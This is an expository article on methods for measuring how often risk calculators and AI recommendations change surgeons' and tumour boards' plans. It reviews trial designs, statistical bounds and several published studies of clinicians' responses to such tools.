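*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sorts yes-or-no decisions into four classes. For a fixed recommendation from the tool, the class depends on whether the person's decision would match it with the tool hidden and whether it would match with the tool shown. The last two columns below give invented figures for two tools, each with 100 cases.

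| Class | Matches if hidden | Matches if shown | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Yes | Yes | 80 | 92 |
| Yielding | No | Yes | 12 | 0 |
| Contrarian | Yes | No | 3 | 0 |
| Never aligned | No | No | 5 | 8 |

Surgeons who can see the output agree with each tool in 92% of cases. But Tool A changed 15 plans (the yielding and contrarian cases) and Tool B changed none, so concordance can't distinguish a tool with considerable influence from one with none.

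Contrarian decisions can be sensible. A surgeon might plan to operate because she guesses the risk of serious complications at 5%. If the calculator recommends surgery but estimates that risk at 12%, she could reasonably decide to drain the gallbladder instead. The output has then changed her plan, even though she rejected the recommendation.

When there are more than two options, the tool can change the surgeon's plan even in a "never aligned" case. For example, a surgeon who had planned antibiotics might decide to drain the gallbladder because the tool recommended operating. Neither her original plan nor her new one matches the tool's recommendation.

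In silent mode, the hospital runs the tool on real patients but hides the output, so researchers observe the recommendation and the surgeon's decision without it, D(0), but never the decision with it, D(1). For Tool A, they would find disagreement in 17 of 100 cases, 12 of them yielding and 5 never aligned, but they could not tell from the data which were which. If contrarian decisions never occurred, the plan-change rate for a yes-or-no choice could be no higher than 17%, because the tool could change the plan only when the surgeon would otherwise have disagreed with its recommendation.

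Silent mode is much better for finding out whether a tool works on a hospital's own patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent mode, no better than guessing. The developers traced the failure to differences in the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format. After corrections, the AUC was 0.85–0.91. The test was useful because it revealed the failure before any clinician saw the output, but it doesn't show how many plans the corrected model would change.

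Researchers sometimes simulate a tool's effect by replacing the doctor's decision with the tool's and counting the differences. This assumes that the doctor would yield to the tool in every disagreement. Li and Wang (2026) raise this objection in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* to a well-known ultrasound model whose reported reduction in biopsies was simulated. They argue that researchers should judge such tools by the decisions the tools change, and should keep simulated changes separate from observed ones.

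### What a randomised trial leaves open

A randomised trial assigns cases or surgeons by chance to have the tool or not. This makes the two groups alike on average, so the operation rate in the assisted group estimates how often surgeons would operate if everyone had the tool (p₁), and the rate in the other group estimates how often they would operate if no one did (p₀). Staub and colleagues consider this the best design for measuring changes in treatment, partly because it records what doctors did rather than what they said they would do.

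The trial identifies the difference p₁ − p₀. It doesn't identify the plan-change rate, because operations that the tool added and operations that it cancelled offset each other. Suppose surgeons operate on 60% of patients with the tool and 55% without it. Let *a* be the share of patients who would have surgery either way. Then:

- the tool adds an operation in 60% − *a* of cases;
- the tool cancels an operation in 55% − *a* of cases;
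- the plan-change rate is the sum of these, 115% − 2*a*.

The trial doesn't reveal *a*, but arithmetic limits it. It can't exceed 55%, because only 55% have surgery without the tool. It can't be below 15%, because two groups that make up 60% and 55% of the same patients must overlap by at least that much. With *a* at 55%, the tool added operations for 5% of patients and cancelled none, so 5% of plans changed. With *a* at 15%, it added operations for 45% and cancelled them for 40%, so 85% of plans changed. In general:

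|p₁ − p₀| ≤ plan-change rate ≤ min(p₁ + p₀, 2 − p₁ − p₀)

These limits follow from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, a standard result about how far two events can overlap. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) proves that the limits are sharp for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, meaning that each extreme is compatible with the data. A larger trial would measure the 60% and 55% more precisely, but the range would remain about 5% to 85%. The upper end is hard to believe for a risk calculator, since the tool would have to reverse nearly every decision, but that is a judgement about surgeons, and the trial data don't rule out the upper end.

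The same arithmetic applies to accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed experiments in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The radiologists agreed with an expert panel on 90.09% of findings without AI and 90.61% with it. On those averages alone, AI could have changed anywhere from 0.5% to 19.3% of their yes-or-no judgements.

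*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives bounds for patients who share the same characteristics, which can narrow the range when those characteristics predict the decision. Suppose half the patients are fit, with operation rates of 95% with the tool and 90% without, and half are frail, with rates of 25% and 20%. The overall rates are still 60% and 55%, but at most 15% of plans can have changed among the fit patients and at most 45% among the frail ones, so the overall maximum falls from 85% to 30%.

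Researchers can also run the tool silently in the control group, then compare how often surgeons follow the recommendation when they see it with how often their plans match it when they don't. Wang and Baiocchi show that the difference equals the share of yielding decisions if nobody is contrarian. For Tool A, the difference would be 92% − 83% = 9 points, against a true plan-change rate of 15%, because the three contrarian cases break the assumption. The 9 points are still a valid minimum for the plan-change rate, and the comparison is useful because it detects influence even when added and cancelled operations are equal in number.

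### Asking the surgeon twice

The most direct approach is to have the surgeon record a plan before seeing the tool's output and another afterwards. The share of cases in which the two differ is the observed switch rate. Researchers have evaluated scans this way since the 1970s. Meads and Davenport (2009), in *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies*, point out that this design is quicker and easier than a randomised trial but can't directly compare patients' outcomes, because everyone receives the new test.

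The initial plan is the weak point in measuring changed plans. Staub and colleagues warn that doctors may write it with less caution than usual because they know they can revise it. Meads and Davenport add that doctors may put off a firm diagnosis when another test is coming, that stated plans can differ from what doctors actually do, and that enthusiasm for a new technology may bias the answers. Most of these problems inflate the rate of changed plans. Meads and Davenport therefore suggest that if a before-and-after study finds no benefit, a study with a stronger design is unlikely to find one.

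That inference is less safe for AI advice, because writing down a plan may make a surgeon reluctant to abandon it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) assigned veterinary radiologists to one of two ways of working with an AI tool to test whether the workflow affects decisions. Of the 24 selected, 19 completed the task, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. If committing to a plan does make people reluctant to change it, a before-and-after study would understate the influence of a tool that surgeons normally consult before deciding.

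Surgeons also sometimes change their plans when they reassess a case without new information. In *Proximal humeral fractures in children*, Schippers, Gercek and colleagues (2024) showed 22 senior trauma surgeons the same 20 X-rays of broken upper arms twice, in random order. The surgeons' agreement with themselves on whether to operate had a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how often they chose each option, that corresponds to a different answer in roughly 8–12% of repeat assessments, depending on how one counts requests for more imaging. The true figure may be higher, because both rounds took place in one session and the surgeons could have remembered their answers.

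Consistency was lower in *A computed tomography based survey study*, which asked raters for treatment decisions on pelvic fractures in three rounds. The kappa was 0.58 for experienced raters and 0.51 for inexperienced ones. With two options, those values allow up to 21% and 25% of decisions to differ between any two rounds. Plans also depend heavily on who makes them. In *The Influence of Computerized Tomography Imaging on Treatment*, surgeons planned treatment for 17 fractures around hip implants before and after seeing a CT scan. Their agreement with one another was poor beforehand (0.336) and no better afterwards (0.254). In cases like these, a small influence can change the plan.

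The observed switch rate includes changes surgeons would have made if merely asked again. Suppose surgeons switch plans in 18% of cases after seeing the calculator's output, but would switch in 10% if asked again without it. The calculator's effect on switching is then 8 percentage points rather than the full 18.

A control arm solves this problem. After the surgeon records her initial plan, a computer randomly assigns the case to one of two arms. She sees the tool's output in one arm, and in the other she reviews the same records again without it, for the same time and with the same questions. She then records a final plan, and researchers subtract the control arm's switch rate from the other arm's. If the tool also runs in the control arm with its output hidden, they can check whether the extra switches go towards its recommendation. The control arm may also improve the initial plans, because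 a surgeon who might never see the output has more reason to write a plan she would act on.

The 8 points are a net figure, like the 5-point difference in operation rates. They equal the plan-change rate only if the tool never prevents a switch. But a tool can prevent one, for example when a surgeon starts to waver, sees that the calculator supports her plan, and keeps to it. For a yes-or-no decision, the plan-change rate could be as high as 28%, if the tool prevented all of the 10% of switches that happen spontaneously and caused all of the 18% observed. The before-and-after study with a control arm therefore narrows the range from 5–85% to 8–28%.

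Noise also makes it easy to misjudge who benefits. Martin points out that if researchers use one unassisted assessment to measure both a radiologist's ability and her improvement, an unusually bad day makes her look less able and the AI look more helpful. He avoids this by measuring her ability on other cases.

### Crossover with a washout period

In a crossover study, each participant judges the same cases in two sessions, one with the tool and one without. Researchers randomise which session comes first and leave a gap, the washout period, so that people forget the cases. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used a gap of 28 days. Participants may drop out during the gap, and in this study 7 of the 34 who started without AI and 10 of the 34 who started with it did not return. If those who found the AI confusing were more likely to drop out, results from the remaining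 51 of 68 participants would make the AI look better than it was.

This design avoids careless initial plans, because participants don't see the output immediately after writing one. However, a surgeon can't treat the same patient twice, so a crossover on the same cases has to use recorded ones. Re-asking noise also remains and may be larger, since judgement may drift more over a month than over ten minutes. Randomising the order doesn't remove this noise, but researchers can measure it by adding a group that works without the tool in both sessions. In one design in Martin's data, participants had AI only at the second review of the same 50 cases, so its effect can't be separated from that of seeing the cases again.

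Crossover studies can help separate changes for the better from changes for the worse. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants assessed the same images two weeks apart. The study counted a case as automation bias if the unaided answer was right, the AI was wrong, and the aided answer was also wrong. This is a sensible way to look for changes for the worse, but some of those participants would have answered wrongly the next time even without the AI, so the count needs the same correction as any other switch rate.

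The pathology study also measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, which suits plans that are numbers. The measure is the distance a person moved divided by the sum of that distance and the distance still separating her from the AI. If a surgeon first plans a 3° bone cut, the planner proposes 7°, and she settles on 6°, she has moved 3° and remains 1° away, so the score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. This is more informative than "changed" or "unchanged", but it doesn't show the size of the change. A move from 3.0° to 3.3° towards a proposal of 3.4° would also score 0.75.

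### When one case affects the next

D(0), treated so far as one definite plan, may depend on the surgeon's past experience with the calculator. A surgeon who has used it for a year may plan differently without it from one who has never seen it, because she may have learned from it, come to depend on it, or lost the habit of estimating risk herself. Even within a trial, her experience with one patient can affect how she treats the next.

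Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways that experience with a tool might change how people respond to its advice. People may follow advice more readily when they see it more often, because they prefer a consistent routine. They may follow it less when the tool flags more cases than they can handle, or after they see the tool make mistakes. All three effects are problems for trials that randomise individual cases.

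Raji and Liu give the example of a trial in Wisconsin in which a single judge saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for the others. Suppose, as in one of their models, that a judge starts to use the score only once she has seen it in more than 60% of her cases. Because she sees it in only half of them during the trial, she always ignores it and the trial shows no effect. If the court then introduced the score for every defendant, she would start to follow it. The original researchers tested for this kind of carry-over between cases and found no evidence of it, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak. Carry-over is therefore a plausible explanation for a null result, though it has not been established in that trial.

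Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four separate effects. They define them by patients' outcomes, but the same comparisons work for plans. Suppose that, six months into a trial, a panel rates as good:

- 80% of plans by surgeons who have never had the tool;
- 88% by surgeons who receive it for the first time that day;
- 84% by surgeons who have had it throughout;
- 77% by surgeons who had it throughout but lose it that day.

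The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, 88 − 80 = 8 points. The *habituation effect* is the difference that prior use makes to assisted plans, 84 − 88 = −4 points. Their sum is the *global effect* of having the tool all along rather than never, 4 points. The *skilling effect* compares surgeons who have just lost the tool with those who never had it, 77 − 80 = −3 points, and a negative value suggests that they have lost skill. The benefit might have shrunk because surgeons accept bad advice or because they ignore good advice. These numbers can't be used to tell which, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out.

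Withdrawing a tool already in use can therefore overstate how much adopting it helped. A hospital that switched it off would see the share of good plans fall from 84% to 77% and might conclude that the tool had added 7 points, when adopting it had added only 4. The 7-point drop does show what would happen if the software failed tomorrow. Even for that purpose, the hospital should randomise when each surgeon loses the tool, or a change in patients or staffing could be mistaken for an effect of the withdrawal.

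Wang and Baiocchi suggest estimating all four effects with a *stepped double wedge* trial. One group of surgeons always has the tool, another never does, a third gains it at staggered times, and a fourth starts with it and loses it at staggered times. At any point after the start, the trial includes surgeons in all four situations listed above.

Randomising each case, a common alternative, mixes these situations. Suppose seeing the tool for the first time makes a surgeon 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and full habituation adds another 20. If she always had the tool, her agreement would rise by 30 points. In a trial that assists a random half of her cases, she becomes only half habituated, and the measured rise is about 20 points. Wang and Baiocchi show that such a trial understates the long-run gain in correct decisions by (1 − p)(2μ − 1)β, where p is the share of assisted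 cases, μ is the tool's accuracy and β is the effect of full habituation. If half the cases are assisted, the tool is right 90% of the time and β is 20 points, the shortfall is 8 points.

The double wedge removes this bias, but its estimates are much less precise because each comparison uses only some of the surgeons. In simulations with a habituation effect of 20 points, it needed about 175 decision-makers to give a smaller overall error than randomising cases. With an effect of 10 points, it needed about 833. Most surgical studies couldn't recruit that many. A small trial would do better to randomise surgeons to having the tool always or never, though this estimates only the global effect.

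Few researchers have looked for any of this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 examined the effects of repeated exposure. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the screening and first coding, and the human reviewer had to correct its answer about repeated exposure for 36 trials.

Cases also cluster by surgeon. Fifty plans by one surgeon reflect one person's training and temperament, so they carry less information than fifty by different surgeons. If ten surgeons are randomised and each plans 50 operations, the trial has 500 cases. With a correlation of 0.1 between plans by the same surgeon, dividing 500 by the usual correction, 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9, leaves the equivalent of about 85 independent cases. Martin calculates his uncertainty by radiologist for this reason, even with 314,400 recorded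 judgements. The main advantage of randomising cases within each surgeon's list is that it cancels much of the variation between surgeons, but ten surgeons are still a weak basis for predicting how others would respond.

Surgeons also influence one another. If a surgeon tells her colleagues that the calculator is unreliable, or fills the last operating slot because of its result, she affects plans in the control group. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole hospitals or departments when that seems likely.

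### What one can claim about one patient

A hospital or court may want to know whether the tool changed a particular patient's plan. If the surgeon saw the calculator's output and operated on the 74-year-old, the relevant quantity is the *probability of necessity*, the chance that the surgeon would not have operated without seeing it. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives the same kind of bounds as above on this probability for outcomes with several ordered grades.

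In the trial with operation rates of 60% and 55%, the tool added an operation for between 5% and 45% of patients. Dividing these figures by the 60% who had surgery with the tool gives a probability of necessity between 8% and 75%. The trial therefore shows only that the calculator might have changed the plan for this man. It would be wrong to read the 5-point difference in operation rates as a 5% chance that it did.

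Knowing the initial plan narrows this range considerably. Suppose his surgeon wrote "antibiotics", saw the output and changed the plan to surgery. In the before-and-after study with a control arm, 18% of surgeons switched with the output and at most 10% would have switched anyway. So at least 8 of every 18 switches would not have happened without the tool, and the probability of necessity is between 44% and 100%. If she had instead written "surgery" and kept to it, the chance that the tool made any difference would be at most 10/82, or about 12%. These figures are for a typical case in the study and assume that her patient and her consistency resemble those in it.

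A switch towards the tool's recommendation is better evidence that the tool changed the plan than a switch away from it, and a written reason that mentions the 12% risk is better still. A new blood result that arrived at the same time weakens this evidence. The surgeon's recollection is much weaker evidence than the switch or the written reason, because by the time anyone asks what she would have done, she knows both the output and how the operation went.

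When a surgeon uses the tool, the best available evidence of D(0), the plan she would have made for that patient without it, is the plan she recorded before seeing the output. The record needs a time stamp from before the output appeared, and she shouldn't be able to edit it afterwards. The plan also has to be specific enough that a change would be detectable. "Proceed as appropriate" is too vague because it is compatible with everything she might do next.

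The anatomical overlay is harder to test in this way because surgeons don't write down where they are about to cut. A surgeon could mark her intended line on the screen before turning on the overlay and making the first incision, but this is feasible only once or twice in an operation. The hundreds of small movements that follow will have no recorded initial plan, so claims about the overlay's influence on them will have to rest on averages over many patients.

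## How often do surgeons' plans change when they see the AI's output?

Plans made before an operation are the easiest to test, because surgeons have time to write them down and researchers can give hundreds of surgeons the same case. In the largest such test, seeing a bare risk percentage seemed to change surgeons' decisions very little. The percentage came from a calculator built with ordinary statistics rather than AI, but the test is still a good guide to how such a number affects decisions about surgery.

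### Risk calculators

In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016), Sacks and colleagues gave a national sample of surgeons four detailed cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. They randomly assigned 395 surgeons to see the output of a risk calculator and 384 to work from the case description alone. All the surgeons estimated the chance that an operation would cause a serious complication or death, then rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend operating.

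Surgeons who saw the calculator's figure gave estimates closer to it, though in most cases they went only part of the way.

| Case | Calculator's risk | Average estimate without it | Average estimate with it | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel losing its blood supply | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% | 53% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% | 37% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% | All of it |
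| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% | 57% |

The estimates also varied less. For appendicitis, the standard deviation fell from 21.8 to 15.2 percentage points. Sacks and colleagues call the new estimates more accurate, which assumes the calculator's estimates were accurate for these patients.

Surgeons who saw the calculator's output were no more likely to recommend surgery than the control group, even though in all four cases it made surgery look safer than the control group thought it was. The average rating was 3.7 in both groups (p = 0.76). If surgeons' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is a guess, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.14 points.

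For the bowel obstruction, changes of plan in opposite directions could have cancelled out, because many surgeons must have initially estimated the risk of surgery at below the calculator's 14% and learned that it was higher than they thought. This is less plausible for appendicitis, because far fewer surgeons can have initially estimated the risk at below 5%.

In *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* (Tan and colleagues, 2023), the share of urologists in favour of surgery did not differ significantly between those who saw the risks in a visual display, those who saw them as numbers, and those who saw neither, in any of six cases. The study tested whether surgeons might ignore percentages because they are hard to use. Tan and colleagues designed the display with a panel of urologists and wrote cases of prostate, kidney and bladder cancer in which surgery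 was a reasonable choice but not the only one. Of the 333 urologists who took part, 104 saw the display, 111 saw the numbers, and 118 saw neither. The share in favour of surgery ranged from 19.2% for one of the prostate cancers to 68.8% for a bladder cancer that had grown into the muscle.

This null result is weaker evidence of no effect than the one from 2016. When about half of urologists favour surgery, the difference must be about 19 percentage points for two arms of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the display had changed one recommendation in ten in some of the cases, the researchers would probably have missed it.

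Tan and colleagues did find differences in the services that urologists wanted before surgery, such as a heart or lung assessment, but only in some cases. They made at least 18 of these comparisons (six cases, three or more services), so about one would be expected to be significant by chance. If the differences are real, a risk tool can change a patient's care without changing the decision to operate. A study that records only whether surgeons would operate would miss that change.

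The newest of these trials concerns growths in the ducts of the pancreas that occasionally turn into cancer. Doctors usually scan patients with these growths for years, and a risk calculator might show which patients can safely stop. *Evaluating the Influence of a Risk Calculator on Physician Risk Perception* (2026) presented three low-risk patients to 72 clinicians, 37 of whom also saw a calculator's output. Their risk estimates and recommendations on further scanning did not differ significantly from those of the other 35. For each patient, the two groups' average risk estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of each other.

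Here even the estimates didn't change, unlike in 2016. One possible reason is that the participants were specialists, who may already have had a good idea of the risk. According to Veeva's *Clinician Decision Making Regarding Surveillance*, a copy of the trial's registration, the trial was restricted to physicians with expertise in the condition who belong to one of two research consortia. Another possible reason is that the trial was very small, with 35 people in one group and 37 in the other. The difference in recommendations would have to be about 33 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the result rules out little besides a very large effect.

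One trial cited in the review *Artificial Intelligence as the Ultimate Operative Assistant* (2026) randomised clinicians' access to machine-learning predictions of complications after surgery. Its title describes an effect on clinicians' predictions, but this doesn't establish that their decisions changed, since Sacks and colleagues changed predictions without changing the decision.

### Why the estimate can move while the decision stays put

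A surgeon can reasonably lower her estimate of risk by ten points and still recommend the same operation. If she recommends surgery whenever she thinks the risk is below some threshold, a new estimate changes her plan only when the threshold lies between the old estimate and the new one. For example, if she would remove an inflamed appendix at any risk under 30%, she would operate whether she estimated the risk at 24% or 13%.

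How far a risk estimate moves is a poor guide to how many plans change. The pancreatic trial was small, but the researchers asked clinicians at what level of cancer risk they would change their recommendation. For the first patient, the median answer was 9%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2% to 13%. If all of these clinicians had started with an estimate of 13% and a calculator had lowered it to 9%, about a quarter would have switched from scanning to stopping, because about a quarter had thresholds in that range. If the calculator had instead lowered the estimate from 30% to 14%, four times as far, at most a quarter would have switched, because only a quarter had thresholds above 13%.

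The spread of thresholds also explains why surgeons can come to agree about the risk but still disagree about the treatment. Two specialists who both put the risk at 6% will make opposite recommendations if one has a threshold of 2% and the other 13%. A calculator can't settle that disagreement, because it estimates only the risk, not how much risk is worth taking.

The 2016 calculator also covered only one of the four things a surgeon has to weigh, the risk of operating. The others are the benefit of operating and the risk and benefit of not operating. HealthExec, a trade publication, quotes a companion paper by Sacks and colleagues, which found that surgeons were more likely to operate when they saw more benefit in surgery and more risk in not operating. A surgeon who expects the patient with the dying bowel to die within days without an operation will probably recommend one whether the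 estimated risk of operating is 65% or 44%.

Tan prefers a more psychological explanation. According to UroToday's *The Effect of Visual and Numeric Risk Information on Surgeon Behavior*, he thinks the urologists' behaviour confirms how intuitive surgical decisions are. A follow-up to the experiment, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, makes the claim in its title. The "gist" of a risk is its rough meaning to a person, such as "dangerous, but waiting is worse". If surgeons decide by gist, a more exact percentage will change the number they report but not their decision.

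This may well be true, but unchanged recommendations aren't much evidence for it, since a surgeon who calculates carefully and has a high threshold would give the same answers. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would need to find surgeons whose estimates cross their own stated thresholds but who still don't change their plans. The pancreatic trial collected the necessary data (estimates, thresholds and recommendations), but its clinicians' estimates hardly moved, and there were only 72 of them.

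All three trials also used written cases, so the surgeons didn't have to explain the number to a frightened patient, who might have reacted to it more strongly than they did.

### When the tool recommends a treatment

A calculator's percentage seems to lose its influence when surgeons have to infer an option from it. A chatbot can name the option directly, which should make its influence easier to see. However, most studies of such recommendations are worse than the calculator trials, and their findings take some work to interpret.

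Gęca, Roviello and colleagues (2025), in *A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability*, surveyed surgeons in connection with a gastric cancer conference in Siena in October 2024. They asked when a surgeon should try to remove an advanced stomach tumour, and how much else to take out with it. After 58 surgeons answered, the researchers showed them ChatGPT-4o's answers to the same questions, labelled as ChatGPT's, and invited them to retake the survey, which 48 did.

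Some answers changed much more than others between the two rounds. In both rounds, almost 80% of surgeons said that being able to remove a tumour is different from having a good reason to remove it. But the share who would inspect the lining of the abdominal wall during a keyhole examination rose from 43.6% to 72.3% (p = 0.005), and the share who would decide at the start of an operation that they were aiming for a cure fell from 45.5% to 28.3%.

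These are changes in the group's percentages. The surgeons replied anonymously, and Gęca and colleagues didn't compare each person's first and second answers, so we don't know how many surgeons changed their answers. Ten people also dropped out before answering a second time. Support for restricting multi-organ operations to hospitals with proven low complication rates rose from 60.3% (35 of 58) to 77.1% (37 of 48). If the ten who left had all given some other answer the first time, two surgeons switching to this one would account for the entire increase.

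Dropout can't explain all of the change. The percentages for the abdominal lining correspond to 24 of 55 surgeons favouring inspection in the first round and 34 of 47 in the second. Even if all 24 came back, and the three who had skipped the question favoured inspection all along, at least seven surgeons must have changed their answer. That is a minimum of 15% of those who replied the second time, on one of the questions with the largest shifts.

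It is unclear whether ChatGPT changed their minds, because the study had no control group. Some of the seven might have switched anyway, perhaps after hearing a talk or arguing with a colleague at the conference. It also isn't always clear that opinions moved towards the AI's. Support for a "more conservative approach" after chemotherapy rose from 8.9% to 25.0%, which Gęca and colleagues read as movement towards the AI. But they define that approach as doing less extensive surgery when the tumour has responded well, and they describe the AI as holding to fixed criteria regardless of response, so the two positions may differ.

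The questions were about general criteria, not individual patients, so it is also unclear how many operations would change. A surgeon can endorse a stricter rule on a form and still make an exception for her next patient. Nobody assessed whether the new answers were better, though Gęca and colleagues think they were closer to guidelines. They acknowledge that following the AI strictly could deny some patients an operation that might have cured them.

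### Tumour boards

Many hospitals make cancer decisions in a tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists who agree on a recommendation. This suits a before-and-after test, because the board already records its plan. Most researchers have instead measured concordance, the agreement between the AI and the board. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed 29 publications and put concordance at 62–76% across several cancers.

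Liu and colleagues also report that AI changed the board's decision in approximately 15% of cases, a figure that comes from a single study. In *Stage II colon cancer*, Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025) compared a board's past decisions on 179 patients with ChatGPT-5's recommendations. The options were no further treatment, a single type of chemotherapy, and a stronger combination. The board and ChatGPT-5 disagreed about 29.6% of patients. According to Liu and colleagues, the board then reviewed those cases again with the AI's output and changed its recommendation in about half of them, which gives the 15%.

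This number may be unreliable. In their summary, Birsin and colleagues describe a retrospective comparison and don't mention the board reconsidering its decisions. The details are also hard to reconcile. Half of the 53 disagreements is about 26 changed decisions, and Liu and colleagues write that most of the changes were from observation to chemotherapy. But the board and the AI disagreed about whether to give chemotherapy for only 16 patients, so the board would have had to adopt the AI's recommendation for nearly all of them. That is possible, but the board would have been remarkably deferential, which doesn't fit well with the review's description of a board that sensibly overrules the AI in frail patients. The review also isn't very careful elsewhere. Its rules exclude review articles, but its table of included studies lists several.

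Even if the 15% figure is right, all of those changes were to drugs given after the operation, and no surgical plan changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI identified undertreated patients, because the board changed its mind after seeing the output. This reasoning is circular, since the board would also have changed its mind if the output had persuaded it to recommend unnecessary chemotherapy.

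A much better but very small test took place at the university hospital in Mainz. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, ran two language models on the files of 17 real patients before the tumor board met. The board members didn't know which patients these were. They discussed each case as usual and reached a decision before seeing what the models recommended. Their initial plans were probably not careless, because as far as the board knew, its first decisions were final.

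The board changed one of 17 recommendations (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%). It added an examination after one model pointed out an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. The cancer treatment stayed the same.

The models' first choices differed from the board's far more often than the board changed its plans. One model's first choice matched the board's first-line treatment for 6 of the 17 patients, and the other's matched for 7. A simulation that assumed the board always adopted the model's first choice would have predicted a change in about 60% of cases, ten times the real figure.

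The 6% figure may not be typical, for two reasons. The ethics committee allowed the board to change a recommendation only if a model raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged, so members could not change it simply because they preferred the model's suggestion. The models were also small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and members flagged information that could harm the patient in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other. Members also said in 30% and 23% of their ratings, respectively, that the output could improve the board's decision, so asking people whether a tool might help gives a much more favorable result than counting the decisions it changed.

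An earlier study from Mainz, *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models*, found that ChatGPT-4o agreed with the board on 84% of 25 simulated patients and Llama 3 on 92%. The models were different and the cases probably more clear-cut, but these results alone would have suggested that the tools would work well in the real meeting.

Tumour boards' recommendations also vary between hospitals, so they are not a fixed standard. *The imitation game* compared four language models with the tumour boards of 21 sarcoma centres on the same five patients. The best model matched the boards' most common recommendation in 60% of cases. That rate is less poor than it seems, because the boards differed so widely that a model that agreed perfectly with one hospital would have disagreed with many of the others.

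### What the knee-ligament study can't tell

Surgeons who rebuild a torn anterior cruciate ligament sometimes add a second procedure on the outer side of the knee to stop it from twisting, but they disagree about which patients need it. Giusti, Susca and colleagues (2025), in *When Should I Be Associating a Lateral Extra‐Articular Procedure*, presented 40 hypothetical patients to an AI model and to 22 very experienced knee surgeons. The surgeons' decisions agreed with the AI's recommendation 92.7% of the time when it favored the extra procedure, 70.9% when it advised against it, and about 83% overall.

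The AI had no influence on any of these decisions, because the surgeons never saw its output. Giusti and colleagues had also trained the model partly on expert surgeons' decisions, so the agreement mainly shows that it could reproduce them. The 83% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the surgeons chose the extra procedure in about 66% of their decisions, and a program that recommended it for every knee would have agreed with them that often.

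The study does indicate how many plans could change if surgeons saw the tool's output. Surgeons disagreed with the tool in about 17% of decisions. In about 12%, they wanted a procedure that the AI didn't recommend, and the reverse was true in about 4%. If surgeons always followed the AI, most of the changes would be cancelled procedures. It is unclear whether that would benefit patients, since Giusti and colleagues cite trials on both sides.

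They then turn the pattern of agreement into a score for deciding when to add the procedure. A patient gets 10 points for being male, as many as for a positive result on the main physical test for a twisting knee, and at most 2 points for playing a demanding sport. Being male scores so highly because surgeons and the AI agreed more often about men (91.1%) than about women (75.7%). But agreement about men is no reason to operate on them. The score uses concordance as if it measured who benefits from the procedure.

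### Did the plans get better?

Few studies assess whether changes to plans were improvements as well as counting them. The most ambitious is the developers' own evaluation of OrthoPilot, a language-model system for bone and joint care at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. The system looks up a patient's scans, laboratory results and notes, searches guidelines and research papers, and recommends what to do at each stage from admission to rehabilitation. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover study of 1,870 complex cases, in which physicians managed 16.6% of cases successfully through the whole chain of decisions without the system and 27.2% with it.

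Li and colleagues report the quality of the decisions, not how many changed. A gain of 10.6 points means the system changed at least one decision in at least 10.6% of cases, apart from sampling error. The true share could be far higher, because a case with several changed decisions can still count as a failure, and nearly three-quarters of cases failed even with the system. It is unclear how many of the changes were to the operation. The chain also includes diagnoses, drug orders, discharge and rehabilitation, so a physician could turn a failure into a success without changing the surgical plan.

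Who defines success also matters. In the retrospective tests, Li and colleagues scored open-ended plans by how many elements they covered of a reference answer taken from patients' records. The system had learned from 183,472 patients at one large hospital, Ruijin, and the main benchmark came from the same hospital's records. A high score there partly means that the system plans the way Ruijin's doctors do. They may be very good doctors, but the score still has some of the same problems as concordance. More reassuringly, the scores closely followed the rankings that 12 orthopaedic specialists gave to the same answers.

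Li and colleagues then ran a randomised deployment with 8,240 inpatients over eight months. The number of patients treated per bed rose by 9.7%, and patients reported better access to information about their health. The field needs randomised trials with real patients like this one, but its headline results are about throughput and patient experience. A hospital can treat more patients per bed by finishing paperwork sooner, without changing any operation. Judging whether the plans were better would require data on how many patients had complications, needed a second operation or could walk without pain a year later.

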